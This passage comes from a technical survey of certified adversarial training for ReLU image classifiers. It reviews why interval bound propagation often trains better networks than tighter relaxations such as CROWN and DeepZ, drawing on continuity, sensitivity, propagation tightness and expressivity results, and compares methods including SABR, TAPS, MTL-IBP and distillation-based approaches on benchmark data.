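Jovanović and colleagues show both problems by running gradient descent on two loss landscapes, one from CROWN with jumps and one from DeepZ with high sensitivity. Each network has one input, two hidden layers of 10 neurons and two outputs, with random integer weights from −4 to 4. The CROWN run lasted 20 epochs with an initial learning rate of 0.02, and the DeepZ run lasted 100 epochs with an initial rate of 0.005. For each case, they sampled multiple networks and chose the one that best illustrated the behaviour, so the examples show that gradient descent can fail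 in these ways but not how often it does.

Balauca and colleagues also plotted the losses of a more realistic network, a small convolutional one trained against PGD, as they moved its weights along the gradient of the CROWN loss. The CROWN and CROWN-IBP losses had jumps and fluctuated strongly, and the CROWN loss had a local minimum close to the starting weights. The interval loss was continuous and smooth. This is evidence that the problem exists outside toy examples, though the plot covers only one direction in the weight space of one network.

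### How much the degree can explain

The degrees of 20,100 and 60,000 are upper limits for the worst case, in which every ReLU layer is unstable. If all the ReLUs in a layer are stable for a given image, that layer merges with the affine layers on either side. In the five-layer network, this reduces the limit to 200 for DeepZ, CROWN and CROWN-IBP. Jovanović and colleagues use this to explain why DeepZ does well at small radii, where many ReLUs are stable. When they measure sensitivity during training, they count only the layers with at least one unstable ReLU, so a layer with one unstable ReLU counts as much as a layer with 100.

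Even if every ReLU is unstable, these limits on the degree are higher than necessary. The rule for affine layers multiplies the degree by 100, as if the 100 fractions had no denominators in common. In the CROWN-IBP bound, each of the 200 hidden ReLUs contributes a single denominator, its u − l, of degree 1. Putting the whole bound over the product of these denominators gives one fraction of degree at most 201, instead of 20,100. For DeepZ and CROWN, the bounds of all the neurons in a layer share a common denominator, and a similar count gives at most 101² = 10,201, instead of 60,000.

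With two more layers, the sharper limits are 301 for CROWN-IBP and 101³ = 1,030,301 for DeepZ. The order of the relaxations doesn't change, but the sharper limit for CROWN-IBP grows linearly with the number of ReLUs, whereas the published formula grows exponentially with depth. By this count, CROWN-IBP is much closer to intervals than to DeepZ.

The definition also varies only the first-layer weights, whereas training changes all of them. If every layer varies, the interval bound of the five-layer network has degree 3, because the weights of its three affine layers multiply one another. If only the last layer varies, all five bounds are piecewise linear and the difference between them disappears. The relaxations differ most when only the first layer varies, as in the definition.

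Another weakness is that the degree ignores the coefficients. The function 1000δ has degree 1 and 0.001δ² has degree 2, but a step of δ = 0.01 changes the first by 10 and the second by one ten-millionth. Sensitivity in this sense measures how complicated a function may be, not how strongly it reacts to a small change. A fraction of very high degree may still be almost straight over a training step.

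A degree of 1 also does not rule out local minima. The interval bound has degree 1 only between the points where a weight changes sign or a ReLU changes state. Its slope can change at those points, and a piecewise linear function can have any number of local minima. A low degree alone therefore does not explain why the interval loss should be easy to minimise. That depends on how many of these slope changes occur during training and how large they are.

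Jovanović and colleagues treat continuity as a yes-or-no property, so a jump of one millionth counts the same as a jump of 2. They suggest counting the jumps along a line through weight space instead, but this count doesn't measure their size either. Continuity also overlaps with smoothness, discussed in the previous section. Balauca and colleagues express smoothness as a limit on how fast the loss can change, and any loss with a jump violates that limit.

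Jovanović summarises the theory in a table that marks continuity and sensitivity as favourable or unfavourable for each of the five relaxations. Only intervals are marked favourable on both. hBox fails on continuity, DeepZ on sensitivity, and CROWN and CROWN-IBP on both. With only five relaxations, many other properties that set intervals apart would fit the results equally well.

The marks also don't correctly rank the other four relaxations, since CROWN-IBP has both flaws but trained better than DeepZ, which has one. Jovanović and colleagues answer that the actual degree is lower for CROWN-IBP. This is reasonable, but it relies on the size of a limit on the degree, and the degree a trained network reaches can be far from that limit.

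## Testing continuity and sensitivity in training, 2022

If jumps and high sensitivity explain the paradox, relaxations with these properties should train worse networks than intervals do, and removing the properties should help. Jovanović and colleagues tested this by training networks with five relaxations on four datasets, and then altering the relaxations.

### Tightness on eight networks

They measured tightness by CR-AUC (CR stands for certified robustness), the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius described in the first section. They used eight networks, all trained without a relaxation.

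The largest radius was 0.07 for ordinary training, 0.15 for PGD training at ε = 0.1, and 0.4 for PGD training at ε = 0.3, so scores can be compared only within a row.

| Network | Training | Intervals | hBox | CROWN-IBP bound | DeepZ | CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, convolutional | Ordinary | 0.73 | 1.76 | 2.15 | 3.00 | 3.36 |
| MNIST, convolutional | PGD, 0.1 | 0.91 | 4.76 | 4.20 | 9.21 | 9.77 |
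| MNIST, convolutional | PGD, 0.3 | 1.94 | 10.45 | 8.85 | 20.97 | 22.75 |
| MNIST, fully connected | Ordinary | 0.47 | 1.42 | 1.50 | 2.63 | 2.86 |
| MNIST, fully connected | PGD, 0.1 | 0.63 | 2.70 | 2.73 | 6.21 | 6.74 |
| MNIST, fully connected | PGD, 0.3 | 2.22 | 11.44 | 13.55 | 21.57 | 22.63 |
| Fashion-MNIST, convolutional | Ordinary | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.70 | 1.11 | 1.19 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | Ordinary | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.28 |

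CROWN, DeepZ and intervals keep the same order of tightness throughout, but the CROWN-IBP bound is tighter than hBox on five of the networks and looser on three.

Zhang and colleagues had found that training with intervals can reverse this order. On a convolutional MNIST network trained with intervals at ε = 0.3, intervals certified 86.8% of images, CROWN 46.7% and DeepZ 12.4%.

### Five relaxations on four datasets

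For the main comparison, Jovanović and colleagues used a five-layer fully connected network and a three-layer convolutional one, plus a four-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10. The radius was 0.3 on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and 8/255 on SVHN and CIFAR-10. They certified each network with the same relaxation they had used to train it. The table gives certified accuracy.

| Dataset | Network | Intervals | hBox | CROWN-IBP bound | DeepZ | CROWN |
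|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Fully connected | 74.0% | 57.0% | 70.5% | 64.2% | 57.3% |
| MNIST | Convolutional | 86.8% | 83.7% | 75.4% | 69.8% | 70.2% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Fully connected | 40.4% | 39.6% | 41.1% | 35.0% | 30.2% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Convolutional | 52.0% | 47.1% | 40.0% | 34.0% | 31.5% |
| SVHN | Convolutional | 28.9% | 23.6% | 27.5% | 24.5% | 23.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | Convolutional | 29.0% | 20.0% | 24.3% | 22.8% | – |

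CROWN ran out of memory on the CIFAR-10 network. Intervals won 22 of the 23 pairwise comparisons and lost one, to the CROWN-IBP bound on the fully connected Fashion-MNIST network.

Among the tighter relaxations, however, performance does not consistently fall as tightness increases. DeepZ is much tighter than hBox, yet each beats the other on three networks. *Connecting Certified and Adversarial Training* (2023) cites this study for the claim that more precise bounds give strictly worse performance, but the results do not support a claim that strong.

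In 15 of the 23 comparisons, including all five with CROWN and all three on CIFAR-10, the network trained with the tighter relaxation has a lower accuracy under PGD than the interval network's certified accuracy, so no verifier could give it a higher certified accuracy. Two of the three gaps on CIFAR-10 are narrow, with PGD accuracies of 28.6% for the network trained with DeepZ and 28.7% for the one trained with the CROWN-IBP bound, compared with a certified accuracy of 29.0% for the interval network.

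The other eight comparisons are less certain. On the convolutional MNIST network, training with DeepZ gives 17 points lower certified accuracy than training with intervals, but less than three points lower accuracy under attack (87.0% against 89.7%). Part of the 17-point gap comes from the certification method, since CROWN could certify 74.0% of images on the same DeepZ-trained network. Balauca and colleagues later removed this problem by using one complete verifier for every network.

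hBox is a different case. On both MNIST networks trained with hBox, plain intervals certify exactly as many images as hBox does, 83.7% and 57.0%. hBox's extra precision therefore certified nothing more at the end of training. The weights it found are worse than those from interval training even when intervals do the certifying.

Unequal training schedules also complicate the comparison. On CIFAR-10, training with intervals and the CROWN-IBP bound ran for 3,200 epochs in batches of 512 images, while hBox and DeepZ ran for 240 epochs in batches of 50 and used random projections. The numbers of weight updates were fairly close, at roughly 310,000 and 240,000, but the interval network was trained on each image 13 times as often. On SVHN the schedules were 2,200 and 100 epochs, although Jovanović and colleagues report that longer training did not help the relaxations with the shorter schedule.

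Such differences are common in this field. Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2025) built a shared benchmark, *CTBench*, to remove them. They argue that earlier evaluations often used different schedules and certification methods, and that researchers had systematically under-tuned the training settings.

### Jumps and sensitivity during training

To check that jumps occur outside toy examples, Jovanović and colleagues took a normally trained fully connected MNIST network and moved its first-layer weights along the gradient of one output's lower bound, at ε = 0.15. The bound jumped when computed with hBox, CROWN or CROWN-IBP, most often with CROWN, but not with intervals or DeepZ.

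Similar measurements during training showed that hBox had many jumps at the start, when many ReLUs were switching between stable and unstable, and fewer once the ReLUs settled. By then CROWN had more jumps than hBox, because a larger share of its ReLUs stayed unstable. DeepZ became highly sensitive very early in training.

The jumps are direct observations of the bound. The sensitivity figures are weaker evidence because they are only the theoretical limits on the degree from the previous section. Neither result links a particular jump or bend to a training step in the wrong direction.

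### Seeds and training settings

Jovanović and colleagues repeated interval training with ten random seeds. The other relaxations took too much computation to repeat.

| Dataset | Network | Lowest | Average | Highest | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Fully connected | 65.0% | 70.7% | 74.0% | 2.5 |
| MNIST | Convolutional | 85.0% | 86.1% | 86.8% | 0.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Fully connected | 38.8% | 41.5% | 45.0% | 1.8 |
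| Fashion-MNIST | Convolutional | 50.0% | 51.3% | 52.2% | 0.9 |

In the main comparison, both MNIST figures for intervals are the best of the ten runs, because the researchers had tuned the settings on that seed. On the fully connected network, the CROWN-IBP bound's 70.5% is level with the interval average, though it too is a single run with tuned settings. The one exception to the paradox, the CROWN-IBP bound's 41.1% on Fashion-MNIST, is also within the noise, slightly below the interval average of 41.5%.

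They also retrained both MNIST networks with each of 11 changes to the training setup: four ways of choosing the starting weights, a different penalty on the weights, a doubled or halved learning rate, a simpler optimiser (SGD instead of Adam), and training on 10%, 30% or 50% of the images. Intervals were the best of the five relaxations in 19 of the 22 cases.

The evidence is stronger for the convolutional network, where intervals stayed at least 15 points ahead of both DeepZ and CROWN in every setting. They lost only to hBox, by about a point with 10% of the images and 0.3 points with 50%. On the fully connected network, doubling the learning rate cut the score for interval training to 61.1%, while the CROWN-IBP bound reached 70.3%. In five of the other ten settings, intervals led the next-best relaxation by less than two points, which is within one standard deviation.

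hBox was erratic. On the convolutional network it fell to about 69% with two of the four choices of starting weights and with the doubled learning rate, but stayed above 80% otherwise. Jumps could cause this by making the outcome depend on the exact path of training. But CROWN has more jumps and varied less.

### Repairing the relaxations

If a flaw in a relaxation causes poor training, removing the flaw should help. Jovanović and colleagues combined the plausible upper and lower lines for each ReLU case, then discarded the unsound combinations and any that another combination clearly beat. They also added some hybrids, for a total of 19 modified relaxations. The table shows the CROWN-based relaxations that illustrate the main repairs, with their certified accuracy on MNIST at ε = 0.3.

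| Relaxation | Jumps | CR-AUC | Fully connected | Convolutional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | No | 0.73 | 74.0% | 86.8% |
| CROWN | Yes | 3.36 | 57.3% | 70.2% |
| Lower slope fixed at 1 | Yes | 2.11 | 28.0% | 61.8% |
| Lower slope fixed at 1, also when the ReLU is always off | No | 0.00 | 18.4% | 18.4% |
| Lower slope fixed at 0 | Yes | 3.01 | 44.6% | 82.6% |
| Lower slope fixed at 0, also when the ReLU is always on | No | 1.31 | 72.4% | 85.2% |
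| Soft switch | No | 3.24 | 65.5% | 73.0% |
| Interval inner bounds (the CROWN-IBP bound) | Yes | 2.15 | 70.5% | 75.4% |
| Soft switch and interval inner bounds | No | 2.15 | 72.0% | 79.6% |

CROWN's lower bound jumps because it switches between two slopes, so an obvious fix is to keep one slope throughout. With slope 1, the bound instead jumps when a ReLU becomes stable. For inputs in [−3, 0.01], the lower bound is −3, but it becomes 0 once the upper end falls to 0. Using y ≥ x for stable ReLUs as well removes this jump, but it gives a lower bound of −3 to a neuron that always outputs 0. The resulting relaxation certified almost nothing on a normal network.

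With slope 0, the jump occurs when a ReLU becomes always on and its lower bound changes from y ≥ 0 to y = x. The repair uses y ≥ l for ReLUs that are always on, which loses much of the tightness but not all of it. Certified accuracy rose from 44.6% to 72.4% on the fully connected network and from 82.6% to 85.2% on the convolutional one. This supports the importance of continuity, since removing the jump improved accuracy even though it made the relaxation looser.

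The soft switch keeps both of CROWN's slopes but moves between them gradually. Following a similar repair to a DeepZ variant, the lower slope is

σ(γ(l/u − u/l)), with σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ).

For γ = 1, the slope is 0.06 at l = −3 and u = 1, exactly ½ at l = −u, and 0.94 at l = −1 and u = 3. The soft switch improved CROWN by 8.2 and 2.8 points with little loss of tightness. It improved CROWN-IBP by 1.5 and 4.2 points with no change in CR-AUC. These comparisons are the cleanest test of continuity in the paper because little else changes, though each figure comes from one run. The soft switch does not remove the high sensitivity.

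Interval inner bounds reduce the sensitivity. They improved CROWN, the soft version of CROWN, and DeepZ by 5 to 13 points on both networks. DeepZ, for example, rose from 64.2% to 72.1% on one network and from 69.8% to 76.7% on the other, while its CR-AUC fell from 3.00 to 1.98. The gain is hard to attribute to reduced sensitivity alone, because the change also makes the relaxation looser and more like interval training.

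None of the 19 modifications beat the interval results of 74.0% and 86.8%. But 74.0% was the best of ten seeds, and three modifications exceed the interval average of 70.7% on the fully connected network. The best of them reached 72.4% and 85.2%, which is within the range of the interval seeds on both networks. It therefore failed to improve on intervals, but the results don't show that it was worse. Jovanović considers it more promising to keep the existing relaxations and change the training procedure.

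### Loosened intervals with and without jumps

Repairs change several properties at once. To trade tightness against continuity more directly, Jovanović and colleagues made intervals deliberately looser in two ways. The continuous version widens the range before every ReLU by a fixed amount ω at each end:

[l − ω, u + ω].

The version with jumps uses

[l − ω(⌈Fl⌉ − Fl), u + ω(Fu − ⌊Fu⌋)],

where ⌈ ⌉ rounds up and ⌊ ⌋ rounds down. It widens each end by less than ω, so it is always tighter than the continuous version. F sets the number of jumps. With ω = 1 and F = 1, an upper bound of 1.99 becomes 2.98, but an upper bound of 2 stays at 2. With F = 10, a jump like this occurs every 0.1.

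They trained the convolutional MNIST network with each version and averaged certified accuracy at ε = 0.3 over four seeds:

| Version | ω = 0.01 | ω = 0.5 | ω = 1 | ω = 1.5 | ω = 2 | ω = 3 | ω = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No jumps | 85.4% | 82.0% | 80.0% | 77.3% | 73.4% | 45.4% | 13.4% |
| F = 1 | 85.8% | 83.1% | 81.8% | 79.6% | 78.3% | 73.8% | 21.1% |
| F = 10 | 85.8% | 82.5% | 80.8% | 77.6% | 75.6% | 32.7% | 11.3% |
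| F = 100 | 86.1% | 82.0% | 79.9% | 76.7% | 68.0% | 20.1% | 11.3% |
| F = 300 | 86.2% | 82.3% | 79.0% | 71.9% | 24.9% | 11.3% | 11.3% |
| F = 1000 | 86.1% | 81.9% | 57.0% | 11.3% | 11.3% | 11.3% | 11.3% |

In the first row, accuracy falls steadily as ω grows, which shows that tightness does help when the bound stays continuous. With F = 1, the tighter version is more accurate at every ω despite its jumps. With many jumps it is less accurate, falling 23 points below the continuous version at ω = 1 and F = 1000. At ω = 0.01, the versions differ by less than a point, about as much as results vary between seeds. Some averages at large ω are unreliable because training failed completely for some seeds. At ω = 3 and F = 10, for example, the standard deviation is 22 points.

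Jovanović and colleagues conclude that continuity matters more, relative to tightness, as bounds get looser. But the jumps also grow with ω, so the table cannot separate the effect of looseness from that of jump size. In the jumpy version, each bound also moves 1 + ωF times as fast between jumps as the interval bound it replaces, or 1,001 times as fast for ω = 1 and F = 1000. Gradients are therefore misleading everywhere, not just next to a jump. This may explain much of the collapse.

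### The missing relaxation

Tightness, continuity and sensitivity together still do not determine how well a relaxation trains. One of the modifications, which bounds an unstable ReLU by y ≥ x and y ≤ u, is discontinuous and has low sensitivity and a CR-AUC of 1.67. hBox is nearly the same on all three properties, with a CR-AUC of 1.76, but it certified 57.0% and 83.7% on the two MNIST networks, while the modification certified 18.2% and 17.6%.

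This may partly be because Jovanović and colleagues computed these tightness scores at radii up to 0.07 but trained for a radius of 0.3. For a ReLU with inputs in [−r, r], the modified relaxation allows outputs anywhere in [−r, r], whereas hBox allows only [0, r]. Without this shrinking at each ReLU, the ranges could grow out of control over several layers when the radius is large.

The account also implies that a relaxation that is tighter than intervals, continuous and insensitive should train better than intervals do, but the main experiments could not test this. Four of the 19 modifications are continuous and insensitive, but all four are looser than intervals, as measured by CR-AUC, and none certified more than 19% on either network.

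In *Certified Defenses*, the 2021 version of the paper, Jovanović and colleagues tested a parallelogram relaxation on a very small problem. It keeps the lower sides of the triangle, y ≥ 0 and y ≥ x, and replaces the sloping upper side with y ≤ u and y ≤ x − l. This relaxation is continuous and fairly tight, and none of its slopes depend on l and u. Training with it means solving linear programs and differentiating through the solutions, so they used a network with two layers of 20 neurons and 1,024 MNIST images compressed to 16 numbers each.

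At ε = 0.3 the parallelogram certified 52.3% of images and the triangle 52.4%, compared with 50.5% for DeepZ, 50.3% for hBox, 49.1% for intervals and 44.1% for CROWN. The order fits the prediction, but the lead over intervals is only about three points and comes from a single run. The triangle did just as well as the parallelogram even though its upper slope depends on l and u, so this experiment gives no sign that sensitivity mattered. Memory limits ruled out larger networks. The 2021 version stated that continuity and sensitivity resolve the paradox, while the version published in 2022 called the findings a first step.

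## How interval training makes loose bounds tight, 2022–2026

The flaws of tighter bounds only partly explain why they often train worse networks. The other reason is that networks adapt to the interval bound during training, as Gowal and colleagues observed in 2018. In *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023) worked out which weights make interval bounds exact and measured how close trained networks come to having them.

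### Propagation tightness

The analysis starts with a linear network, which has no ReLUs. Its two layers compute h = W₁x and y = W₂h, and each input can move by at most ε. The network is equivalent to the single matrix W₂W₁, so the radii of the smallest box around the possible outputs are the row sums of |W₂W₁| times ε. Interval propagation takes absolute values at each layer separately, so the radii of its box are the row sums of |W₂||W₁| times ε. Propagation tightness, τ, is the radius of the smallest box divided by the radius of the interval box. At τ = 1 the intervals are exact, and at τ = 0.01 they are 100 times too wide.

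For example, a network might have inputs a and b between −1 and 1, hidden neurons p = 2a − b and q = a + 3b, and output p + q. The output equals 3a + 2b, so its true radius is 5. Interval arithmetic gives p a radius of 3 and q a radius of 4, which add up to 7, so τ = 5/7. The error comes from b, which reaches the output by two paths with weights −1 and 3. These weights partly cancel in the true output, but interval arithmetic adds their absolute values.

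Input j affects output i through each hidden neuron k, with weight W₂ᵢₖW₁ₖⱼ. The tightest box uses the absolute value of the sum of these weights, while interval propagation uses the sum of their absolute values. The two are equal exactly when all the nonzero weights have the same sign, so interval bounds on a two-layer linear network are exact for every input box if and only if this holds for every pair of input and output.

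The example meets this condition if p is changed to 2a + b, which gives a radius of 7 by both methods, or to 2a, which gives 6. Either change also alters the function the network computes.

The condition is much more restrictive when the network has several outputs. If no weight is zero and one input pushes two outputs in the same direction, every other input must also push them in the same direction. For a d × d matrix W₂W₁, only 2d − 1 of the d² signs are free, or 19 of 100 when d = 10. Such a network could not use one pixel as evidence for both "cat" and "dog" and another as evidence for "cat" and against "dog". Zero weights relax the restriction, because a missing path cannot cancel anything. This may be one reason Gowal and colleagues found so many filter weights close to zero after interval training.

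For a ReLU network, Mao and colleagues use a local version of τ. They fix an image, keep only the neurons that are active for it, and compare how fast the two boxes grow as ε rises from zero. On a small MNIST network, the local version differed from the exact values by at most about 0.5% up to the training radius of 0.05, and by 2.2% at a radius of 0.1.

### Tightness before and after training

With random weights, intervals are extremely loose. Each entry of W₂W₁ is a sum of d products with random signs, where d is now the number of hidden neurons. The sum typically grows like √d, but the sum of the absolute values grows like d, so the tightness τ is about √(π/(2d)), or 0.056 for 500 hidden neurons. Depth makes the intervals looser still. For a six-layer linear network with at least 500 neurons in every hidden layer, τ is at most 0.056³, which makes the intervals more than 5,000 times too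 wide.

Scaling the weights does not change τ. For example, halving every weight in a layer halves both the best box and the interval box. Shrinking the weights can therefore lower the certified loss, but the intervals become more accurate only if the signs or relative sizes of the weights change.

Mao and colleagues prove that interval training pushes τ upwards in linear networks under certain conditions. They split the interval loss into the loss at ε = 0 and the extra loss from the perturbation, and show that a small gradient step on the extra loss cannot reduce τ. The conditions are strict, so the measurements are better evidence than the theorem. One of them requires the best box to be much less sensitive to weight changes than the interval box. If the network widens the input box tenfold, the best box can be at most about a twentieth as sensitive.

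The table shows five training methods on the same four-layer CIFAR-10 architecture. IBP-R is adversarial training with a weak penalty computed from interval bounds. SABR, described below, applies interval bounds to only a small part of the perturbation set. The accuracies for COLT and IBP-R come from earlier papers.

| Method | ε | Tightness | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
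| PGD | 2/255 | 0.001 | 81.2% | – |
| COLT | 2/255 | 0.009 | 78.4% | 60.7% |
| IBP-R | 2/255 | 0.033 | 78.2% | 62.0% |
| SABR | 2/255 | 0.182 | 75.6% | 57.7% |
| Intervals | 2/255 | 0.803 | 63.0% | 51.3% |
| PGD | 8/255 | 0.007 | 69.3% | – |
| COLT | 8/255 | 0.057 | 51.7% | 26.7% |
| IBP-R | 8/255 | 0.124 | 51.4% | 27.9% |
| SABR | 8/255 | 0.950 | 48.2% | 31.2% |
| Intervals | 8/255 | 0.977 | 42.2% | 31.0% |

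Interval training makes the bounds nearly exact at 8/255, where the interval box is only about 2% wider than the tightest possible box. At both radii, clean accuracy falls as the bounds get tighter, because the network loses cancellation between paths, which many useful functions depend on.

At a perturbation radius of 2/255, the networks with the highest certified accuracy have intervals that are 30 to 100 times too wide. A complete verifier certifies these networks, so their intervals don't have to be tight. At 8/255, the two networks with nearly exact intervals have the highest certified accuracy.

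A small network trained at many radii shows the same change. Up to ε = 0.005, a little over 1/255, interval training's restrictions lowered both certified and clean accuracy. From ε = 0.01 upwards, the benefit of easier certification outweighed this loss. PGD training barely changed tightness at any radius.

### Width and depth

If tightness limits what a network can learn, the architecture should matter. Mao and colleagues used interval training on CIFAR-10 networks with 3 to 13 layers, at a perturbation radius of 2/255. Certified accuracy on the training images, which shows how well a network can fit them, peaked at seven layers. Tightness fell up to that depth and then rose, which suggests that training had to restrict the deeper networks more to keep their intervals narrow.

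Increasing the width from half to 16 times the normal value, by contrast, kept raising certified accuracy on the training images, though by less and less. A theorem about linear compression suggests why width is needed. Suppose a layer compresses high-dimensional data into k numbers and the next layer reconstructs it. If the data has only k underlying dimensions, individual points can be reconstructed exactly, but the boxes around them still grow. For k = 100 and a random choice of those dimensions, the tightest possible output box is about 8 times as wide as the original, and the box computed by interval propagation is about 64 times as wide. If the layer has as many units as the data has coordinates, it can copy its input, and the box does not grow.

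Doubling the width of a seven-layer network changed certified accuracy on test images only modestly. At 2/255, accuracy rose from 55.85% to 56.18% with interval training, from 60.87% to 62.03% with IBP-R and from 62.84% to 63.28% with SABR. At 8/255, it rose 0.8 points with SABR and fell 0.2 points with interval training.

### What networks can compute when intervals certify them

The restrictions on signs apply to a fixed architecture. A larger network might compute the same function with tighter interval bounds. Baader, Mirman and Vechev (2019) proved in *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* that any continuous function f on a closed and bounded set can be approximated by a ReLU network with nearly exact interval bounds. For any δ > 0, the network can be chosen so that interval propagation gives the minimum and maximum of f on every box in the set to within δ.

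Their illustration is the function that equals 1 up to x = 0, falls in a straight line to 0 at x = 1, and stays there. Two ways to compute it are

1 − ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1) and ReLU(1 − ReLU(x)).

For x between 0 and 2, interval bounds give a range of [−1, 2] for the first formula and the exact range, [0, 1], for the second. The second bound is exact because each ReLU cuts off one end of the range.

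The general proof uses the same trick. It cuts f into thin horizontal slices and builds each slice from small bumps on a grid, clipping the result so that intervals cannot exceed the slice's height. At most four slices then contribute to the error.

The theorem implies that for any accurate network that a complete verifier can certify, there is another that is about as accurate and can be certified with intervals alone. If training does not find one, either the architecture is too small or the optimiser has failed. Baader and colleagues leave open how large the network must be. With 10 steps per pixel, the grid in their construction would have 10⁷⁸⁴ points for an MNIST image, so the construction does not show how large a practical network must be.

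Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, proved a result that seems to contradict this. Their dataset has three points on a line, with −2 and 2 labeled negative and 0 labeled positive. The function 1 − |x| classifies all three correctly at every radius below 1. No ReLU network of any size can be proved correct at all of these radii using intervals.

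A network f that is robust at every radius below 1 must be positive between −1 and 1 and negative just outside, so f(−1) = f(1) = 0. The paper's main theorem is that whenever a network gives the same output at two different points, some box strictly between them has an interval output that contains this shared value. So some box strictly inside [−1, 1] has an interval output that contains 0, and intervals cannot prove that f is positive on that box, even though it is.

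If a network computes 1 − |x| as 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), intervals give a lower bound of 1 − 2r for x between −r and r, which proves robustness only for r below ½. CROWN is exact here, as it is for |x|, so it proves robustness for every r below 1.

The two theorems are compatible because the impossibility result depends on radii arbitrarily close to the point where the regions touch. At a fixed radius of 0.9, the regions stay 0.2 apart, so Baader and colleagues' theorem guarantees a network that intervals can certify. Mirman and colleagues present their result as explaining the gap between certified and ordinary accuracy, but the theorem supports that explanation only if images of different classes lie almost exactly 2ε apart.

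A second theorem applies at smaller radii, but only to networks with one hidden layer. It considers points spaced 2 apart with alternating labels, where the network outputs exactly 1 or −1 at each point. With ⌈2/α⌉ + 5 or more points, intervals cannot certify any such network at radius α, even though some such networks are robust for any number of points. For α = ½, this limit is reached at 9 points. Interval certification therefore requires deeper networks for some tasks, but in practice depth makes the interval bounds looser.

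### What tighter relaxations add

*Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* requires bounds to be exact on every box, with no error δ. Tighter relaxations have a clear advantage for functions of one variable. CROWN and the triangle relaxation can be exact for convex functions, and multi-neuron relaxations can be exact for every piecewise linear function, using a network with a single hidden layer. Multi-neuron relaxations bound several ReLUs in a layer together, which captures how their outputs depend on one another.

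Many different ReLU networks can represent the same convex function with many kinks, since each ReLU can switch on to the left or to the right of its kink. The triangle relaxation is also exact for exponentially more of these networks than CROWN with a fixed lower slope is. The paper suggests that this would give training more good solutions to find, if it could overcome the optimisation problems of tight bounds.

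With two or more inputs, the advantage in exactness disappears. No ReLU network computes max(x, y) in a way that the triangle relaxation can analyse exactly on every box, and the same holds for every other relaxation that treats ReLUs one at a time. The obvious network is y + ReLU(x − y). For x and y between 0 and 1, the upper side of the triangle gives

y + (x − y + 1)/2 = (x + y + 1)/2,

which reaches 1.5 at x = y = 1, although the true maximum is 1. This is a striking failure, because max(x, y) is easy to bound by hand: one only has to insert the largest x and the largest y.

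Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024) show in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* that multi-neuron relaxations are also inexact on some ReLU networks. One remedy is to add a polynomial number of specially designed ReLUs to the network, which does not work for single-neuron relaxations. Another is to divide the input set into convex pieces, where multi-neuron relaxations also have an advantage over single-neuron ones.

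These theorems concern whether a suitable network exists, not whether gradient descent will find one. With a tighter relaxation, a network might need fewer neurons for the same function, but none of these results measures that reduction on image classifiers.

### Smaller boxes and mixed losses

Since high tightness costs accuracy and is often unnecessary, newer methods ask for less of it. They combine intervals with an attack, so that the training loss lies closer to the true worst case:

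- SABR first runs PGD to find an input with a high loss. It then places a box of radius λε around that input, moved if necessary to stay inside the perturbation set, and propagates only this box. At λ = 1 it is interval training, and as λ approaches 0 it becomes adversarial training.
- TAPS splits the network in two. Intervals enclose what the first part can output, and PGD searches that box for values that the second part handles badly. The intervals overestimate the loss and the attack underestimates it, so the errors partly cancel. STAPS does the same but starts from SABR's small box.
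- MTL-IBP computes both losses over the full perturbation set and minimises (1 − α)·L_PGD + α·L_IBP. A close relative, CC-IBP, mixes the logit differences instead of the losses.

None of these losses is a guaranteed upper bound. Suppose the wrong logit minus the correct one is ReLU(x) + ½ReLU(−x), for x between −1 and 1. The true maximum is 1, at x = 1, and interval bounds give 1.5. If PGD finds x = 1, SABR with λ = 0.2 propagates the box [0.6, 1] and gets 1, while CC-IBP with α = 0.1 gets 1.05. But PGD may start at a negative x and stop at x = −1, where the difference is only ½. SABR then gets 0.5 and CC-IBP 0.6, both well below the true maximum.

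A low training loss therefore does not certify any particular image, so a complete verifier must do that after training. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, Kaulen and colleagues needed 1,311 hours to verify their selected MTL-IBP networks for CIFAR-10 at 2/255. A limit of 100 seconds reduced this to 208 hours and did not change how the methods compared.

SABR's λ directly controls looseness. When Mao and colleagues lowered λ from 1 on a seven-layer network with ε = 2/255, clean and certified accuracy both rose until λ reached 0.4 and tightness fell below 0.5. Across several settings, tightness depended mainly on the size of the propagated box, λε, and much less on ε itself. Much of the restriction that plain interval training imposes is therefore unnecessary for certification at that radius.

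Part of the reported progress came from other changes. In 2021, Shi and colleagues introduced starting weights that keep interval widths roughly constant from layer to layer, a penalty that stabilises early training, and batch normalisation before every ReLU. All the methods above use them. In the *CTBench* benchmark, Mao and colleagues retrained all the methods with equal care. MTL-IBP's lead over interval training in certified accuracy shrank from 10.4 points in the original papers to 8.4 at 2/255, and from 0.5 points to 0.1 at 8/255.

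### Results in 2026

The leading ReLU methods of 2026 still compute their bounds with intervals, but they add a teacher, a network of the same architecture trained against PGD. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) introduced AD-CERT, which trains a student with two losses. The first compares the student's class probabilities on an attacked image with the teacher's on the clean image. The second is the ordinary interval loss. The interval loss needs little weight, and Melis et al. tested weights between 0.0005 and 0.05 on Tiny ImageNet. As they lowered the weight, certified accuracy rose and then dropped sharply. CC-Dist, the method in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, adds a teacher to CC-IBP, but trains the student to match the teacher's last hidden layer instead of its output.

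The table gives the CIFAR-10 figures that Melis and colleagues collected. Those for intervals, SABR, TAPS or STAPS, and MTL-IBP come from *CTBench*.

| Method | Clean, 2/255 | Certified, 2/255 | Clean, 8/255 | Certified, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 67.49% | 55.99% | 48.51% | 35.28% |
| SABR | 77.86% | 63.61% | 52.71% | 35.34% |
| TAPS or STAPS | 77.05% | 64.21% | 49.96% | 35.25% |
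| MTL-IBP | 78.82% | 64.41% | 54.28% | 35.41% |
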